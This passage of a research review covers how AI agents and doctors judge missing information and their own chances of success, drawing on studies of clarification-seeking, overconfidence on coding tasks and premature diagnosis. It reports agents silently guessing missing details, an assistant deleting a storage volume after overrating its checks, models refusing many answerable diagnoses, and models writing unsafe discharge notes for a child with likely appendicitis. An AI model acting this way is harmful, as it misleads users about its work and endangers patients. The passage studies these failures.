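The gap is probably smaller than these figures suggest. Many of the models also called clear questions ambiguous, so some of their apparent awareness was just a tendency to say "ambiguous" when someone raised the possibility. GPT-4 did the opposite, recognising about 90% of the clear questions but no more than 27% of the ambiguous ones. The task also called for a direct answer, which gave the models little encouragement to ask anything.

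Su and Cardie then gave the models relevant Wikipedia passages. Average accuracy on the ambiguous questions rose from 46% to 55%, but the models asked for clarification even less often. As in the search experiments, having material to answer with made the models more likely to answer, even though the passages didn't resolve the ambiguity. A passage about *Annie*, for example, can name the actress in each film but can't show which film the user means.

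More recent agents have the same weakness. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) gave vague requests to deep research agents, which search the web at length and write a report. Every agent most often proceeded without any sign of noticing that something was missing. When agents did notice, they usually stated an assumption and carried on, which didn't reliably improve the answer. The study relied on what the agents wrote, so it would have missed cases where an agent noticed the problem but didn't mention it.

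Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench*, found that leading agents solved up to 89% of tasks when they had all the information, but as little as 4% when a few critical details were missing. The agents could have asked for these details, but they guessed instead and didn't say they were guessing.

### Underestimating how much is missing

An agent that notices a request is incomplete also has to know how many questions to ask. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), at Harvard's Zitnik Lab and Google DeepMind, measured this in *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* using problems for which they could calculate exactly what was missing.

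In a guessing game, a model knows only that an animal can swim and that it is a shark, a dolphin, a penguin or a turtle. To be sure of the answer, the model may need three more facts: whether the animal has gills, lays eggs and has feathers. The smallest number of facts that is certain to settle the answer is called k, so here k is 3. A lucky model can finish sooner, because if it learns that the animal has gills, the answer must be the shark.

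Huang and colleagues tested GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and several open models, though not all of them on every task. In a set of logic puzzles, models mistook an incomplete problem for a complete one in only 0.6% of cases. But when two or more facts were missing, they correctly said how many less than half the time. When exactly two were missing, they guessed too low four times as often as too high.

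Knowing the right number helped only a little, because the models still had to work out which facts they needed. They could solve the same puzzles when given the missing facts, so the reasoning wasn't too hard for them. Their written reasoning also supports this explanation. A model was more likely to end up with enough information if it had mentioned the relevant facts at the start, but saying that something was missing made almost no difference.

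Models usually recovered from an irrelevant first question if they kept asking. When their second question was useful, 12 of 14 models ended up with enough information about as often as when their first question was useful, with a difference of no more than five percentage points. The more facts were missing, the more strongly a model's success was linked to the number of questions it asked. Stopping early therefore seems to have hurt models more than asking an irrelevant first question.

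These tests did not penalise models for asking questions, so a model had no reason to stop before the answer was certain. In practice, asking a busy person for four facts one after another interrupts them, so some of the early stops would be sensible.

Huang and colleagues also show why ordinary test scores can hide the problem. On an existing set of medical questions, a 30-billion-parameter model got about 60% to 70% right from the incomplete first description alone. A developer who checked only the final answers would credit the model for these, even though it had skipped the questions a careful adviser would have asked. Their own tests repeat each problem with each possible answer as the correct one, so a model can't score well by guessing the most likely answer.

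Whether an agent asks for clarification depends a good deal on its harness, the software around the model. *AM-Bench* (2026) ran several models in several harnesses and recorded how often they asked. The rate varied about twice as much between harnesses (a standard deviation of 7.4 percentage points) as between models (3.9 points). This is encouraging for developers, who can change a harness much more easily than a model.

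*AM-Bench* estimated that if agents had received the information they requested, they would have completed more tasks but broken the user's constraints nearly as often. One possible reason is that an agent has to suspect that a constraint exists before it can ask about it.

### First attempts in research work

Much real work, unlike most of the problems discussed so far, has no single right answer, so the agent must judge whether its own draft is good enough. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks that employees of the research group Epoch AI regularly do, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and graded the results by the standard they apply to people's work. The highest-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

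*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported results for six models, including two of the strongest available. None met the employee standard on any task. On research tasks, the models tended to rely on their first attempts, reuse existing ideas and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people.

That preference suggests a different fault from the one Zhang and colleagues found. Their agents correctly judged the search results useless but carried on anyway. A model that rates its first draft above a better one has misjudged the draft, and by that judgement it has no reason to continue. Requiring it to write five drafts might produce a better one, but the model could still submit the wrong one.

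## Does a model judge itself better as it gains experience?

Experience often makes a model more or less confident without making it better at predicting which tasks it will fail. Some models grow more cautious after seeing that they have failed, while others hardly change. During long tasks, several become more confident that they will succeed, even when they go on to fail. Most of the evidence comes from programming, where tests can show whether a program works. Almost no one has asked models how much they would improve with more practice, which would be the closest equivalent to a student's judgement of learning.

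### Nine contracts

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) gave Llama, GPT and Claude models 1,140 short Python tasks. The newest models were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Before a model wrote any code, the researchers asked the model how likely it was to solve the task in one attempt. They switched off hidden reasoning, because a model that reasons first could solve the task before making its prediction.

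Every model predicted that it would solve more tasks than it did. Most were better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they would solve from the ones they wouldn't. More capable Claude models were less overconfident and tended to be better at telling these tasks apart, but Llama and GPT models showed no such trend. Even so, several Llama and GPT models were better at telling them apart than most of the Claude models.

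Barkan and colleagues then tested whether the models would learn from failure. They offered each model nine contracts in a row, each for one programming task. For each one, the model stated its chance of success and chose whether to accept. A correct program earned a dollar, an incorrect one cost a dollar, and declining cost nothing. Earlier contracts and results stayed in the model's context, and the researchers instructed it to treat past failures as a sign of overconfidence.

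The researchers drew the tasks from 271 that every model had solved and 193 that every model had failed. They ran all 512 possible orders of solvable and unsolvable tasks, so half the contracts were worth taking. A model that accepted every contract would make nothing on average, as would one that declined every contract. A model that accepted only the tasks it could solve would make an average of 50 cents per contract.

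By the fifth contract, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was accepting about half of its offers, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and roughly broke even. The Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 improved their profits the most, while Claude Opus 4 did worse than every Sonnet model. Even on the ninth contract, every model's average prediction was above 50%.

Profits rose mainly because the models accepted fewer contracts. Suppose a model estimates a 90% chance of success on every contract it can fulfil and 80% on every one it can't. If it accepts anything above 70%, it takes them all and makes nothing. If it raises its threshold to 85%, it makes the maximum profit without getting any better at telling the two groups apart. Real estimates for the two groups overlap heavily, but a higher threshold can still help. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's AUROC, which measures how well its estimates separate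 the two groups, did not improve.

Any learner would have struggled to improve its discrimination much here. By the ninth contract, a model had seen at most eight results, and none for the contracts it had declined. From eight results, a learner that expects to succeed 80% of the time can discover that its true rate is nearer half, but it can learn little about which kinds of task cause its failures. The models' continued overconfidence is therefore the clearer fault. Liu and colleagues describe another study in which models, unlike people, struggled to adjust their confidence based on past performance.

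### Sensible decisions from mistaken estimates

Barkan and colleagues found that the models' decisions were roughly rational given their own estimates. For each level of profit so far, nearly all decisions fitted a threshold, with the model accepting contracts it rated above the threshold and declining those below. The models chose poorly because they applied a reasonable rule to wrong probabilities, like the assistant that deleted a volume after overestimating how accurate its checks were.

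The thresholds also showed that the models were risk-averse. Each contract could gain or lose a dollar, so accepting every contract with more than a 50% chance of success would maximise average profit, but the models required a higher chance. An 80% threshold, for example, implies that losing a dollar matters four times as much as gaining one, since 0.8 × 1 = 0.2 × 4. This explains how a small drop in confidence could greatly change a model's behaviour. A model with an 80% threshold would start declining contracts if its ratings of them fell from 85% to 75%.

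The evidence for rationality is weaker than it looks. Barkan and colleagues also calculated how much each model seemed to value each level of profit, and found that the models always valued more profit above less. Their method guarantees this result, because any threshold between 0% and 100% implies that an extra dollar has positive value. The remaining evidence is how consistently the models kept to a threshold. But each model stated its probability immediately before its decision, in the same reply, which made it easy to keep the two consistent.

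That might explain the contrast with the search agents that kept querying a broken tool when their own estimates favoured answering. Those agents gave their estimates in a separate copy of the conversation, so the estimates were not in their context when they chose what to do. No one has tested whether search agents would act on their estimates if they had to write them down first.

### Confidence during a long task

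A model working on a large program learns more about it as it reads files and sees test results. Barkan and colleagues expected this to improve the model's predictions of its own success. They gave ten models from OpenAI and Anthropic 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults to repair. A model could use its tools up to 70 times, and after each use it estimated its chance of eventually succeeding. The researchers told the models that they would judge the accuracy of these estimates, not whether the repair worked.

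The Claude Sonnet models grew more overconfident as they worked. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the experiment, became much less overconfident. Models that reasoned at length before each step did no better than the others, and sometimes did worse.

The Sonnet models' discrimination improved early in a task and then fell below its starting level. Their confidence at first rose quickly on tasks they went on to solve, which made those tasks easier to distinguish from the ones they went on to fail. But it also rose gradually on the failed tasks, until confidence in the two groups was more similar. Several Sonnet models discriminated much better when asked to reflect on the finished repair. Most OpenAI models' discrimination improved as they worked, although only four of the ten versions tested had a reliably higher AUROC at the end than after their first step.

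An agent can also predict failure late in a task without any insight into its work, because long attempts are often in trouble. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, tested this with the small model Qwen2.5-7B in two text-based games and a simulated online shop. A formula that used only the step number and the length of the model's output predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.86. After Hathidara removed the influence of these two cues, the untrained model's stated confidence was close to useless. The OpenAI models may also have relied partly on how long an attempt had run, since every request for an estimate included how many of their 70 tool calls they had used.

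### Before, during and after a repair

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used 100 harder tasks from SWE-bench Pro, where a repair changes an average of about 107 lines across four files. One agent did the repair, and a separate agent built on the same model estimated its chance of success. The second agent made its first estimate before the repair, when it could read the program's code but not run or change it. It then judged unfinished attempts a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way through, and finally reviewed the patch, which is the proposed change to the code.

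GPT-5.2 Codex's reviewers gave its finished patches, on average, a 73% chance of being correct, but only 35% were correct. The other two models were also badly overconfident.

| Model | Actual success | Predicted before the repair | Predicted after seeing the patch | Predicted after looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% |
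| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% |

The estimates separated successes from failures slightly better before the repair than after it, even though the later reviewer could see the patch. GPT's AUROC was 0.62 before (95% CI 0.50 to 0.75) and 0.58 after (0.46 to 0.70), and Claude's was 0.64 before (0.49 to 0.78) and 0.55 after (0.42 to 0.67). The intervals overlap heavily, so these differences could easily be chance. The experiment had only 22 to 35 successes per model, which is enough to establish that the models were overconfident but not when it is best to ask them for an estimate.

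The models became less confident of success as they worked on a repair. Between the first and last checkpoints, GPT's average estimate of its chance of success fell from 67% to 47%, and Claude's fell from 58% to 17%, which was below its actual success rate. The drop barely helped to identify failures, because confidence fell by similar amounts on successful and failed attempts. Claude's estimates fell slightly more on the successful ones. Gemini was a possible exception, since its AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64, but it had the fewest successes of the models.

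GPT's calibration error fell from 0.32 to 0.19 between the first and last checkpoints, while its AUROC stayed at 0.53. When most attempts fail, lowering every estimate brings the average estimate closer to the actual success rate but doesn't show which attempts to stop. A developer who saw only the calibration scores might wrongly think the model had become better at telling which of its attempts would succeed.

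Claude's confidence fell in Kaddour and colleagues' experiment but rose in Barkan and colleagues'. Kaddour and colleagues used harder tasks and newer models, and had a separate agent make the estimates. They also asked that agent to look for signs of confusion, which encourages doubt. Neither experiment varied these features one at a time, so we can't tell which of them reversed the trend. In both, confidence could change a great deal without becoming a better predictor of the result.

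### Asking for bugs first

Kaddour and colleagues then told the reviewing agent to search for bugs and gaps in the patch before giving an estimate. One patch that failed was meant to make a library website return an extra book identifier. An ordinary reviewer saw that it added the identifier to the list of data to fetch, and gave the patch an 85% chance of being correct. The reviewer told to look for bugs found that a later step still left the identifier out of the results, and gave the patch a 25% chance.

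Looking for bugs reduced overconfidence in all three models. The calibration error fell from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT, from 0.66 to 0.53 for Gemini and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude, but all three remained overconfident. The reviews also cost more, at 52 cents each compared with 23 cents.

The instruction could have made the agents more pessimistic about everything, or it could have helped them find real faults. GPT seems to have become more pessimistic, since its estimates fell by 11 points on correct patches and 12 on incorrect ones. A simple statistical correction to the ordinary estimates reduced the calibration error much further, to 0.01. Gemini's estimates fell by 5 points on correct patches and 18 on incorrect ones, and Claude's by 8 and 16. We would expect this pattern if they were finding real faults, but the difference between correct and incorrect patches was not statistically reliable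 for either model. Claude's AUROC rose to 0.64, with a confidence interval from 0.51 to 0.76.

Checking whether other models agreed would not have solved the problem. When the three models estimated their chances of success before a repair, all three estimates fell on the same side of 50% for 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct.

### A patch that looks right

Kaddour and colleagues suggest that seeing a patch draws a reviewer's attention to how plausible it looks and away from how hard the task is. In one example, the agent had to add a new dark-mode setting to a web browser. Before the repair, the estimating agent gave a 45% chance of success because the correct internal name for the setting would be hard to find. After seeing a tidy patch, the reviewer raised this to 82%, but the patch failed.

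Students make a similar mistake when they judge how well they know a word while looking at its translation. An estimate made before the repair depends on the task itself, as does a judgement made with the translation hidden.

The analogy is untested. To match the experiments with larger type, researchers would rewrite an incorrect patch in cleaner or more conventional code, keep the same fault, and check whether the model's confidence rose. Kaddour and colleagues didn't do this. Seeing a patch also didn't generally raise confidence, although the browser example might suggest otherwise. On average, GPT's estimate rose by three points, Claude's fell by three, and Gemini's fell by 22. The case for anchoring therefore rests on individual examples and on small differences in AUROC that may be due to chance.

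*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) also found that agents were overconfident. As another explanation, it suggests that an agent committed to an action tends to justify it instead of criticising it. This might help explain why the Sonnet models grew more confident during their own repairs. It fits the patch reviews less well, because the reviewer had not written the patch. Kaddour and colleagues also swapped patches between models on 25 tasks. GPT rated its own patches 23 points higher than Gemini's, but Gemini rated GPT's patches 19 points higher than its own. A model's preference for its own work therefore can't explain why both were overconfident.

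### Newer models

Tests from late 2026 also found overconfidence. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) asked three models with downloadable weights to predict their success on 100 tasks done by typing commands into a computer. GLM-5.2, a large model, overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points. The much smaller Tmax-9B and Qwen3.5-9B overestimated theirs by 22 and 38 percentage points, respectively.

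Overconfidence differed between the models mostly because their success rates varied more than their predictions. GLM solved about 73% of the tasks, Tmax 55% and Qwen 42%, which implies average predictions of roughly 86%, 77% and 80%. Qwen therefore expected to do slightly better than Tmax, although it solved fewer tasks. On one task from a harder set, GLM and Qwen both predicted an 88% chance of success, but GLM succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen in none. This could happen if models judge mainly by how manageable a task looks, since the task looks the same to both.

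In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) tested a much stronger model, ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra, on unsolved mathematics. In August 2026, the model listed 100 problems in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least an even chance of solving, and gave a probability for each. After the researchers removed problems that were unclear or already solved, 87 remained. The model's predictions averaged 61.7%, which would mean solving about 54, but it solved nine.

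The mathematics is impressive, but the model's calibration was very poor. The gap probably exaggerates its overconfidence on problems in general, because the model chose the problems itself, and any list of problems that a model rates highly will contain many it has overrated. Its ratings still helped to rank the problems. It solved four of the 17 it rated at 75% or higher and five of the other 70. The AUROC was 0.714, but with only nine successes, a rough calculation puts the 95% confidence interval at about 0.5 to 0.9.

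Khaitan and colleagues found that the model often mistook a plausible route to a proof for a proof. It gave itself a 90% chance of solving one problem, but only reduced the problem to a set of inequalities that it couldn't prove. A mathematician could use such ratings to choose which problems to try first, but should not expect the model to solve most of those it rates highly.

These experiments repeat only the predictions made before starting. No one appears to have repeated the contract experiment, or the estimates after every tool call, on the leading models of late 2026, so it is unknown whether those models learn more from their failures than Claude 3.5 Sonnet did.

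### Learning from a marked record

A few results in the context may be too little experience for a model to learn to judge itself better. In *Confidence Comes from Experience*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave models access to hundreds or thousands of their own past attempts. For each attempt, a database stored the task, the model's confidence, whether it succeeded, and a short lesson the model wrote after learning the result.

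When the model finishes a new task and states its confidence, a program finds the 50 past attempts most similar in both task and confidence, and calculates the percentage that succeeded. If the model's confidence is 90% but only 30 of those 50 attempts succeeded, the program's figure is 60%. The model then reads the retrieved records, looks for a mistake it keeps making, and gives a new estimate. The final confidence is the average of the program's figure and the model's new estimate.

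The researchers tested four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, on tasks ranging from exam questions to software repairs. In 23 of 24 comparisons, the method separated successes from failures at least as well as asking the same question ten times and measuring agreement. Its calibration error was also much lower and kept falling as the record grew. On agent tasks, discarding the 10% of attempts with the lowest confidence raised the success rate by up to 8.7 percentage points.

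Experience can improve a model's estimates when there is enough of it and a program tallies the results. Records from another model usually worked nearly as well as the model's own, except where the two models made different mistakes, so much of what the records provide is information about which tasks are hard for models in general. Someone also has to grade the earlier attempts, which is easy for code that has tests and much harder for a research plan.

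### Can a model predict its own learning?

A model that estimates its chances before a long repair has to guess what it will discover along the way. Its estimate therefore combines its present ability with how much it expects to learn, and a wrong estimate doesn't show which part was wrong. Students who make a judgement of learning are also predicting how they will do on a later test. To study the equivalent in a model, an experimenter would ask the model how much it would improve with more examples, practice or training, then provide them and measure the change.

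Very little research tests whether a model judges itself better as it gains experience. *Judgment of Learning* (Huff and Ulakci, 2024) tested whether models could predict people's memory, and did not test the models' own. Liu and colleagues' survey mistakenly describes it as a study of models predicting their own future memory. The study asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o to rate how memorable 45 confusing sentences were, then compared the ratings with how well 78 people recognised sentences they had read. The people's own ratings predicted their memory, but the models' ratings did not reliably predict it. The models' results were too uncertain to show that they predicted memory worse than the people did when each confusing sentence followed one on the same topic.

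A closer attempt is *MAGELLAN* (Gaven, Carta and colleagues, 2025), which trained an agent to choose what to practise. The agent used a language model with 248 million parameters, tiny by current standards, in a text-based game where it picked up objects, grew plants and fed them to animals. The agent chose from 25,000 goals, 80% of which were impossible, such as growing a lion when there was no water for the plants its prey would eat. An agent that practised goals at random would waste most of its time.

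Gaven and colleagues define learning progress as the improvement that further practice would bring:

progress = chance of success after k more attempts − chance of success now

The agent can't observe its future success, so it uses its recent improvement instead. One copy of the language model plays the game, and another learns to estimate the chance of success at each goal. The difference between its current and earlier estimates becomes the predicted progress:

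predicted progress = |estimated chance now − estimated chance earlier|

If the estimated chance of growing a plant has risen from 20% to 50%, the predicted progress is 30 percentage points, and the agent practises that goal more often. Progress is the absolute value of the change, so the agent also returns to goals it has started to forget.

In the game, the method was the only one to reach 90% success on every type of goal without relying on an expert to sort the goals into groups. Its estimates of what the agent could already do carried over to unfamiliar goals, with an average error of 11 percentage points, compared with 53 for a method that tracked only the goals it had practised. Gaven and colleagues tested its predictions of progress only indirectly, by checking whether they led to faster learning.

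The agent's rule is close to the one Metcalfe and Kornell proposed for students, and it has the same weakness. Recent progress predicts future progress poorly when learning is about to speed up or level off. An agent that has never grown a lion has made no progress towards that goal, whether the goal is impossible or the agent is about to learn it. The agent in *MAGELLAN* avoids getting stuck by choosing some goals at random.

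Another difficulty is that training a large model to predict its own learning might change how it learns. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found that fine-tuning helped models predict one of their own behavioural tendencies, but also changed that tendency. One way to avoid this is to have a separate copy of the model make the forecast, as Gaven and colleagues did.

Several researchers have asked models to predict how other systems will learn. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026), the strongest models were much better at recognising a sensible result than predicting one. They could match the settings of a training run to its completed learning curve with 82% to 86% accuracy, but when they had to forecast the curves first, matches based on their forecasts were barely better than chance. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (2026) tested whether newer models,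 including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, could predict the scores that 288 ideas for improving machine-learning systems would produce. Predicting these scores is useful for choosing experiments, but a model could be good at it and still misjudge how much it would gain from reading another file.

A direct test would be fairly simple to run. An experimenter could show a model five worked examples of an unfamiliar kind of problem, then ask it to predict its score on 50 new problems, both with those five examples and after seeing 20 more. The experimenter would then measure the model's actual scores before and after giving it the extra examples. Repeating this across many kinds of problem would show whether the model could identify the ones where more study would help. A second model should also predict the first model's scores from the same information. If its predictions are at least as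 accurate, the first model may only be judging how hard the material looks.

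## Do doctors and medical AI stop investigating too soon?

Doctors and medical AI models both sometimes settle on a diagnosis when the next test or answer would have changed it. In a large experiment from September 2026, making language models wait for more evidence corrected many of their mistakes. None of the studies described here tested doctors and models on the same cases, so they can't show which stops too soon more often.

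### Premature closure in doctors

Premature closure is the failure to keep considering reasonable alternatives after reaching an initial diagnosis. In *Diagnostic error in internal medicine*, Graber, Franklin and Gordon (2005) found that it was the most common single cause of 100 mistaken diagnoses by internists (specialists in adult medicine). They collected the cases from autopsies, hospital quality checks and voluntary reports. Ninety cases involved an injury, and 33 patients died.

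The researchers read the records and interviewed the doctors where they could. They found no fault in seven cases and counted 548 contributing factors in the other 93, about six per case. Faults in thinking contributed to 74% of the 100 errors, and faults in the system, such as poor communication, contributed to 65%. Lack of knowledge was an uncommon factor.

Because the sample contained only errors, it can't show how often stopping at the first plausible diagnosis leads to an error. Doctors who stop there are often right, and the study didn't include those cases. Typical estimates put the rate of diagnostic error at 10% to 15%, according to AHRQ PSNet, a US government website on patient safety. Hindsight can also bias this kind of research, according to the same site.

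A 2013 experiment by Meyer and colleagues avoided some of these problems by giving 118 US internists four written cases with known answers, two easier and two harder. CRICO, which insures Harvard's hospitals and doctors against malpractice claims, summarised the study in *Bold and Wrong*. The doctors received each case in four stages: the patient's history, the physical examination, general test results and definitive test results. After each stage, they listed up to three diagnoses and rated their confidence from 0 to 10. Before the last stage, they also said what further tests, reference material or second opinions they would want.

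The doctors correctly diagnosed 55.3% of the easier cases and 5.8% of the harder ones, but their average confidence fell only from 7.2 to 6.4. More confident doctors asked for fewer extra tests. On the harder cases, the doctors asked for more reference material but generally not for more tests or consultations.

In Nelson and Narens's terms, this looks mainly like a failure of monitoring. The doctors' requests for tests followed their confidence, but their confidence barely changed with the difficulty of the case. The search agents that kept querying a broken tool had the opposite problem, since they recognised that the results were useless and carried on anyway. The experiment is a limited test of stopping, because every doctor saw all four stages and could ask for more tests without penalty. The harder cases may also have been unusually misleading, like Koriat's questions.

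In *Confidence and Certainty in Medical Diagnoses within Acute Healthcare*, Aiyer, Higham and Yeung reviewed 77 studies, 33 of which compared confidence with accuracy. They found little evidence that doctors' confidence was well calibrated, with both overconfidence and underconfidence reported. An underconfident doctor can waste time on tests that won't improve the decision. Experience did not always improve calibration, although experienced clinicians seemed better at spotting complex cases and lowering their confidence. Only five of the 77 studies recorded confidence before the final diagnosis, when doctors still have to decide whether to investigate further.

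### Exam questions with no right answer

In *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, for premature closure. They took 500 questions from MedQA, a test based on US medical licensing exams, and removed the correct option from half of them. The models could choose an option or abstain. When the correct option was missing, the models still chose an answer 55% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) to 81% (Claude Opus 4.7) of the time. Telling them to abstain unless highly confident lowered these rates to between 29% and 65%.

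This error is different from ending an investigation early. The model already has all the evidence it will get, and it has to recognize that the right answer isn't on the list. The ideal learner had the same problem when both storage volumes were live. A model could be poor at this and still judge accurately when to order another scan. Exam questions also nearly always have a right answer among the options, so a model that has seen thousands of them has some reason to pick the closest one.

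Another part of the study tests something closer to stopping early, using 181 health questions that doctors judged to need more context but that contained no signs of danger. The models answered 73% (GPT-5.4) to 96% (DeepSeek R1) of these without asking for clarification. On 180 urgent questions that also lacked context, the failure rate was 5% to 36%. Handler and colleagues conclude that models respond to signs of danger but not to missing information.

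The scoring makes that comparison uncertain. On the low-risk questions, a model failed if it didn't ask for clarification, but on the urgent ones it failed only if it gave advice without directing the patient to suitable care. A model would therefore pass the urgent questions about chest pain if it told every patient to go to hospital and never asked a question.

The study also included requests that doctors had written to provoke unsafe answers. In one, a doctor described a five-year-old with clear signs of appendicitis and asked for notes sending the child home with antibiotics. Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the notes, sometimes naming appendicitis as the leading diagnosis. In those cases, more investigation would not have prevented the error, because the model had already identified the likely illness and failed to act on it.

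### Cases that arrive in stages

*Ask Before You Diagnose* (Presacan, Grama and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model stops too early by giving it the chance to continue. The test, Safe-Psych, splits each of 1,048 notes from a psychiatric hospital in Romania into up to five sections, starting with the patient's symptoms and continuing through psychiatric history, examinations and other illnesses. The model sees one section at a time and can diagnose, ask for more or abstain. Two psychiatrists marked the earliest section at which the evidence supported a diagnosis.

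When told only to give a diagnosis, the models made most of their diagnoses before that point. After the first section, Claude Opus 4.6 asked for more information in over half of the cases that needed it, GPT-5.4 in about a quarter, and Gemini 2.5 Flash in fewer than 10%. Inviting the models to ask or abstain made early diagnoses much less common, but they then missed many diagnoses that the notes supported.

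The same trade-off appeared when models received the whole note. Even when allowed to abstain, most models diagnosed more than 60% of the cases that the psychiatrists had judged insufficient. Mistral 3.1 abstained more often on those cases but also refused to diagnose nearly 60% of the sufficient ones. Permission to abstain seems to have made models generally more cautious without making them much better at telling sufficient cases from insufficient ones.

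Premature diagnoses were less accurate than timely ones. That gap doesn't measure how much waiting would have helped, because the two groups contain different cases. If a patient's first description makes the illness obvious, a model that answers immediately is on time and probably right. A case that takes four sections to settle gives the model more chances to answer too early, and the case is probably harder anyway.

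In *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning*, Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues (2026) gave 32 models 20 difficult cases of blood cancer, each in three rounds: the first visit, the first week in hospital and the plan for long-term treatment. In each round, a model could request one piece of information at a time before giving its diagnosis. In Safe-Psych, by contrast, the next section was always the same, whatever the model asked for.

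The models obtained 57% of the available information in each of the first two rounds but only 26% in the third. Several requested just one or two items in that round and left genetic results unread, although these can determine the treatment. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 68% overall.

Models that obtained more information scored higher, with a correlation of 0.69. This doesn't show that asking for more information caused the higher scores, because stronger models may be better at both asking and diagnosing. The share of information obtained is also a poor measure of judgement, because a doctor who ordered every test would score 100%. The evaluation may also have discouraged requests, since about 41% of them returned no data and the software ended a case after too many wrong requests.

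The models' written reasoning gave few signs that they had stopped investigating too soon. On a scale designed for doctors, 91% of the explanations reached the level proposed for high-quality reasoning. Braitsch and colleagues found errors such as premature closure in only 89 of 1,008 explanations. A supervisor who read only the explanation could easily miss that the model had left an important test unread.

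### Would the models have been right if they had waited?

In *Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?*, Feng, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested this by comparing the same cases with and without an early stop. They turned published case reports into 1,050 diagnostic problems, each with ten possible diagnoses and about 26 findings. A model received one finding at a time and chose either to wait or to give an answer, which ended the case. For each case, the researchers marked the turn when the findings first ruled out all nine wrong diagnoses.

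In one case, a 56-year-old man had been losing hearing in his right ear for a year. The first eight findings covered an old operation, a dull and thickened eardrum, a hearing test and clay-like material in the middle ear. These findings fitted several diagnoses. The ninth, a microscope image of branching fungal threads, showed that he had a fungus ball in his ear. A model that answered "fungus ball" at the sixth finding would be right about the disease but still count as having answered too early.

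On average, the evidence became sufficient at the 21st finding. Nine Qwen, Kimi and DeepSeek models answered before the evidence was sufficient in 16% to 99% of cases, depending on the model. Qwen3-8B, the least capable, almost always did. Larger and newer models answered early less often, but three of them, the two Kimi models and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, failed to answer in 31% to 37% of cases, even after the last finding.

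Letting a model reason at length before each choice made it stop earlier. With reasoning on, each of the seven models tested this way answered too early in at least 94% of cases. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's rate of premature answers rose from 25% to 97%, and its accuracy fell from 71% to 29%. When Zhang and colleagues broke Qwen3-32B's search tool, it also answered sooner with reasoning on. A model that writes an argument for one diagnosis may then treat that argument as evidence, but neither experiment tested this explanation.

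Feng and colleagues asked whether the models that stopped early would have recognised the right diagnosis if they had seen enough evidence. For each case that a model had answered too early, they gave it the findings up to the sufficient turn in a new conversation and measured the probability it assigned to each of the ten diagnoses. Each model now ranked the correct diagnosis first in between 49% and 78% of the cases it had originally got wrong. In the rest, it would probably have been wrong even with enough evidence.

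Finally, they reran every case that a model had answered too early. They blocked any answer before the sufficient turn and gave the model the next finding instead. At that turn they lifted the block without telling the model, which could then answer or keep waiting. The table gives the results for six of the nine models.

| Model | Cases answered too early | Accuracy on those cases | Accuracy when made to wait | Gain across all 1,050 cases (points) |
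|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1,041 | 10.4% | 55.6% | 44.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | 825 | 19.4% | 67.8% | 38.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 522 | 32.6% | 76.2% | 21.7 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 384 | 47.1% | 82.8% | 13.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 258 | 37.2% | 69.4% | 7.9 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 178 | 45.5% | 77.0% | 5.3 |

Across the nine models, waiting changed the answer from wrong to right in 33% to 51% of these cases and from right to wrong in only 2% to 6%. This is much better evidence that stopping early causes errors than the comparison in Safe-Psych, because each case serves as its own control.

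The size of the gain depends on how the researchers built the test. They removed questions that models could answer from superficial clues, so first impressions were often misleading in the remaining cases. Waiting also carried no penalty. A model optimizing only for accuracy would have waited for the last finding every time, despite instructions to answer as soon as the evidence ruled out the alternatives. The researchers didn't try a block that lasted until the end or one that lifted at a random turn, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from stopping at the right moment and how much from seeing more evidence.

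The block also removed a difficulty that doctors face, that of remembering their early diagnoses. When a model tried to answer early, the software deleted the attempt from the conversation. Waiting may help less when earlier diagnoses stay in view, as they did in the blood cancer cases. There, models that began with a wrong or incomplete diagnosis still had one in the third round 66% of the time.

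Developers couldn't use this block in practice because it requires knowing in advance when the evidence will be sufficient. A usable system has to judge that for itself, which CaRT tries to train models to do in medical diagnosis. Feng and colleagues replaced the block with a second call to the same model, which reviews each proposed diagnosis. The reviewer must quote findings that support the diagnosis over the alternatives, and it can consult a library of comparisons between similar diseases. Accuracy rose by 12 to 51 percentage points across five models.

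Removing the library lowered accuracy by 9 to 14.5 points, and removing the reviewer lowered it by 3.5 to 9. These drops weaken the claim that the models already had the knowledge they needed and only stopped at the wrong time.

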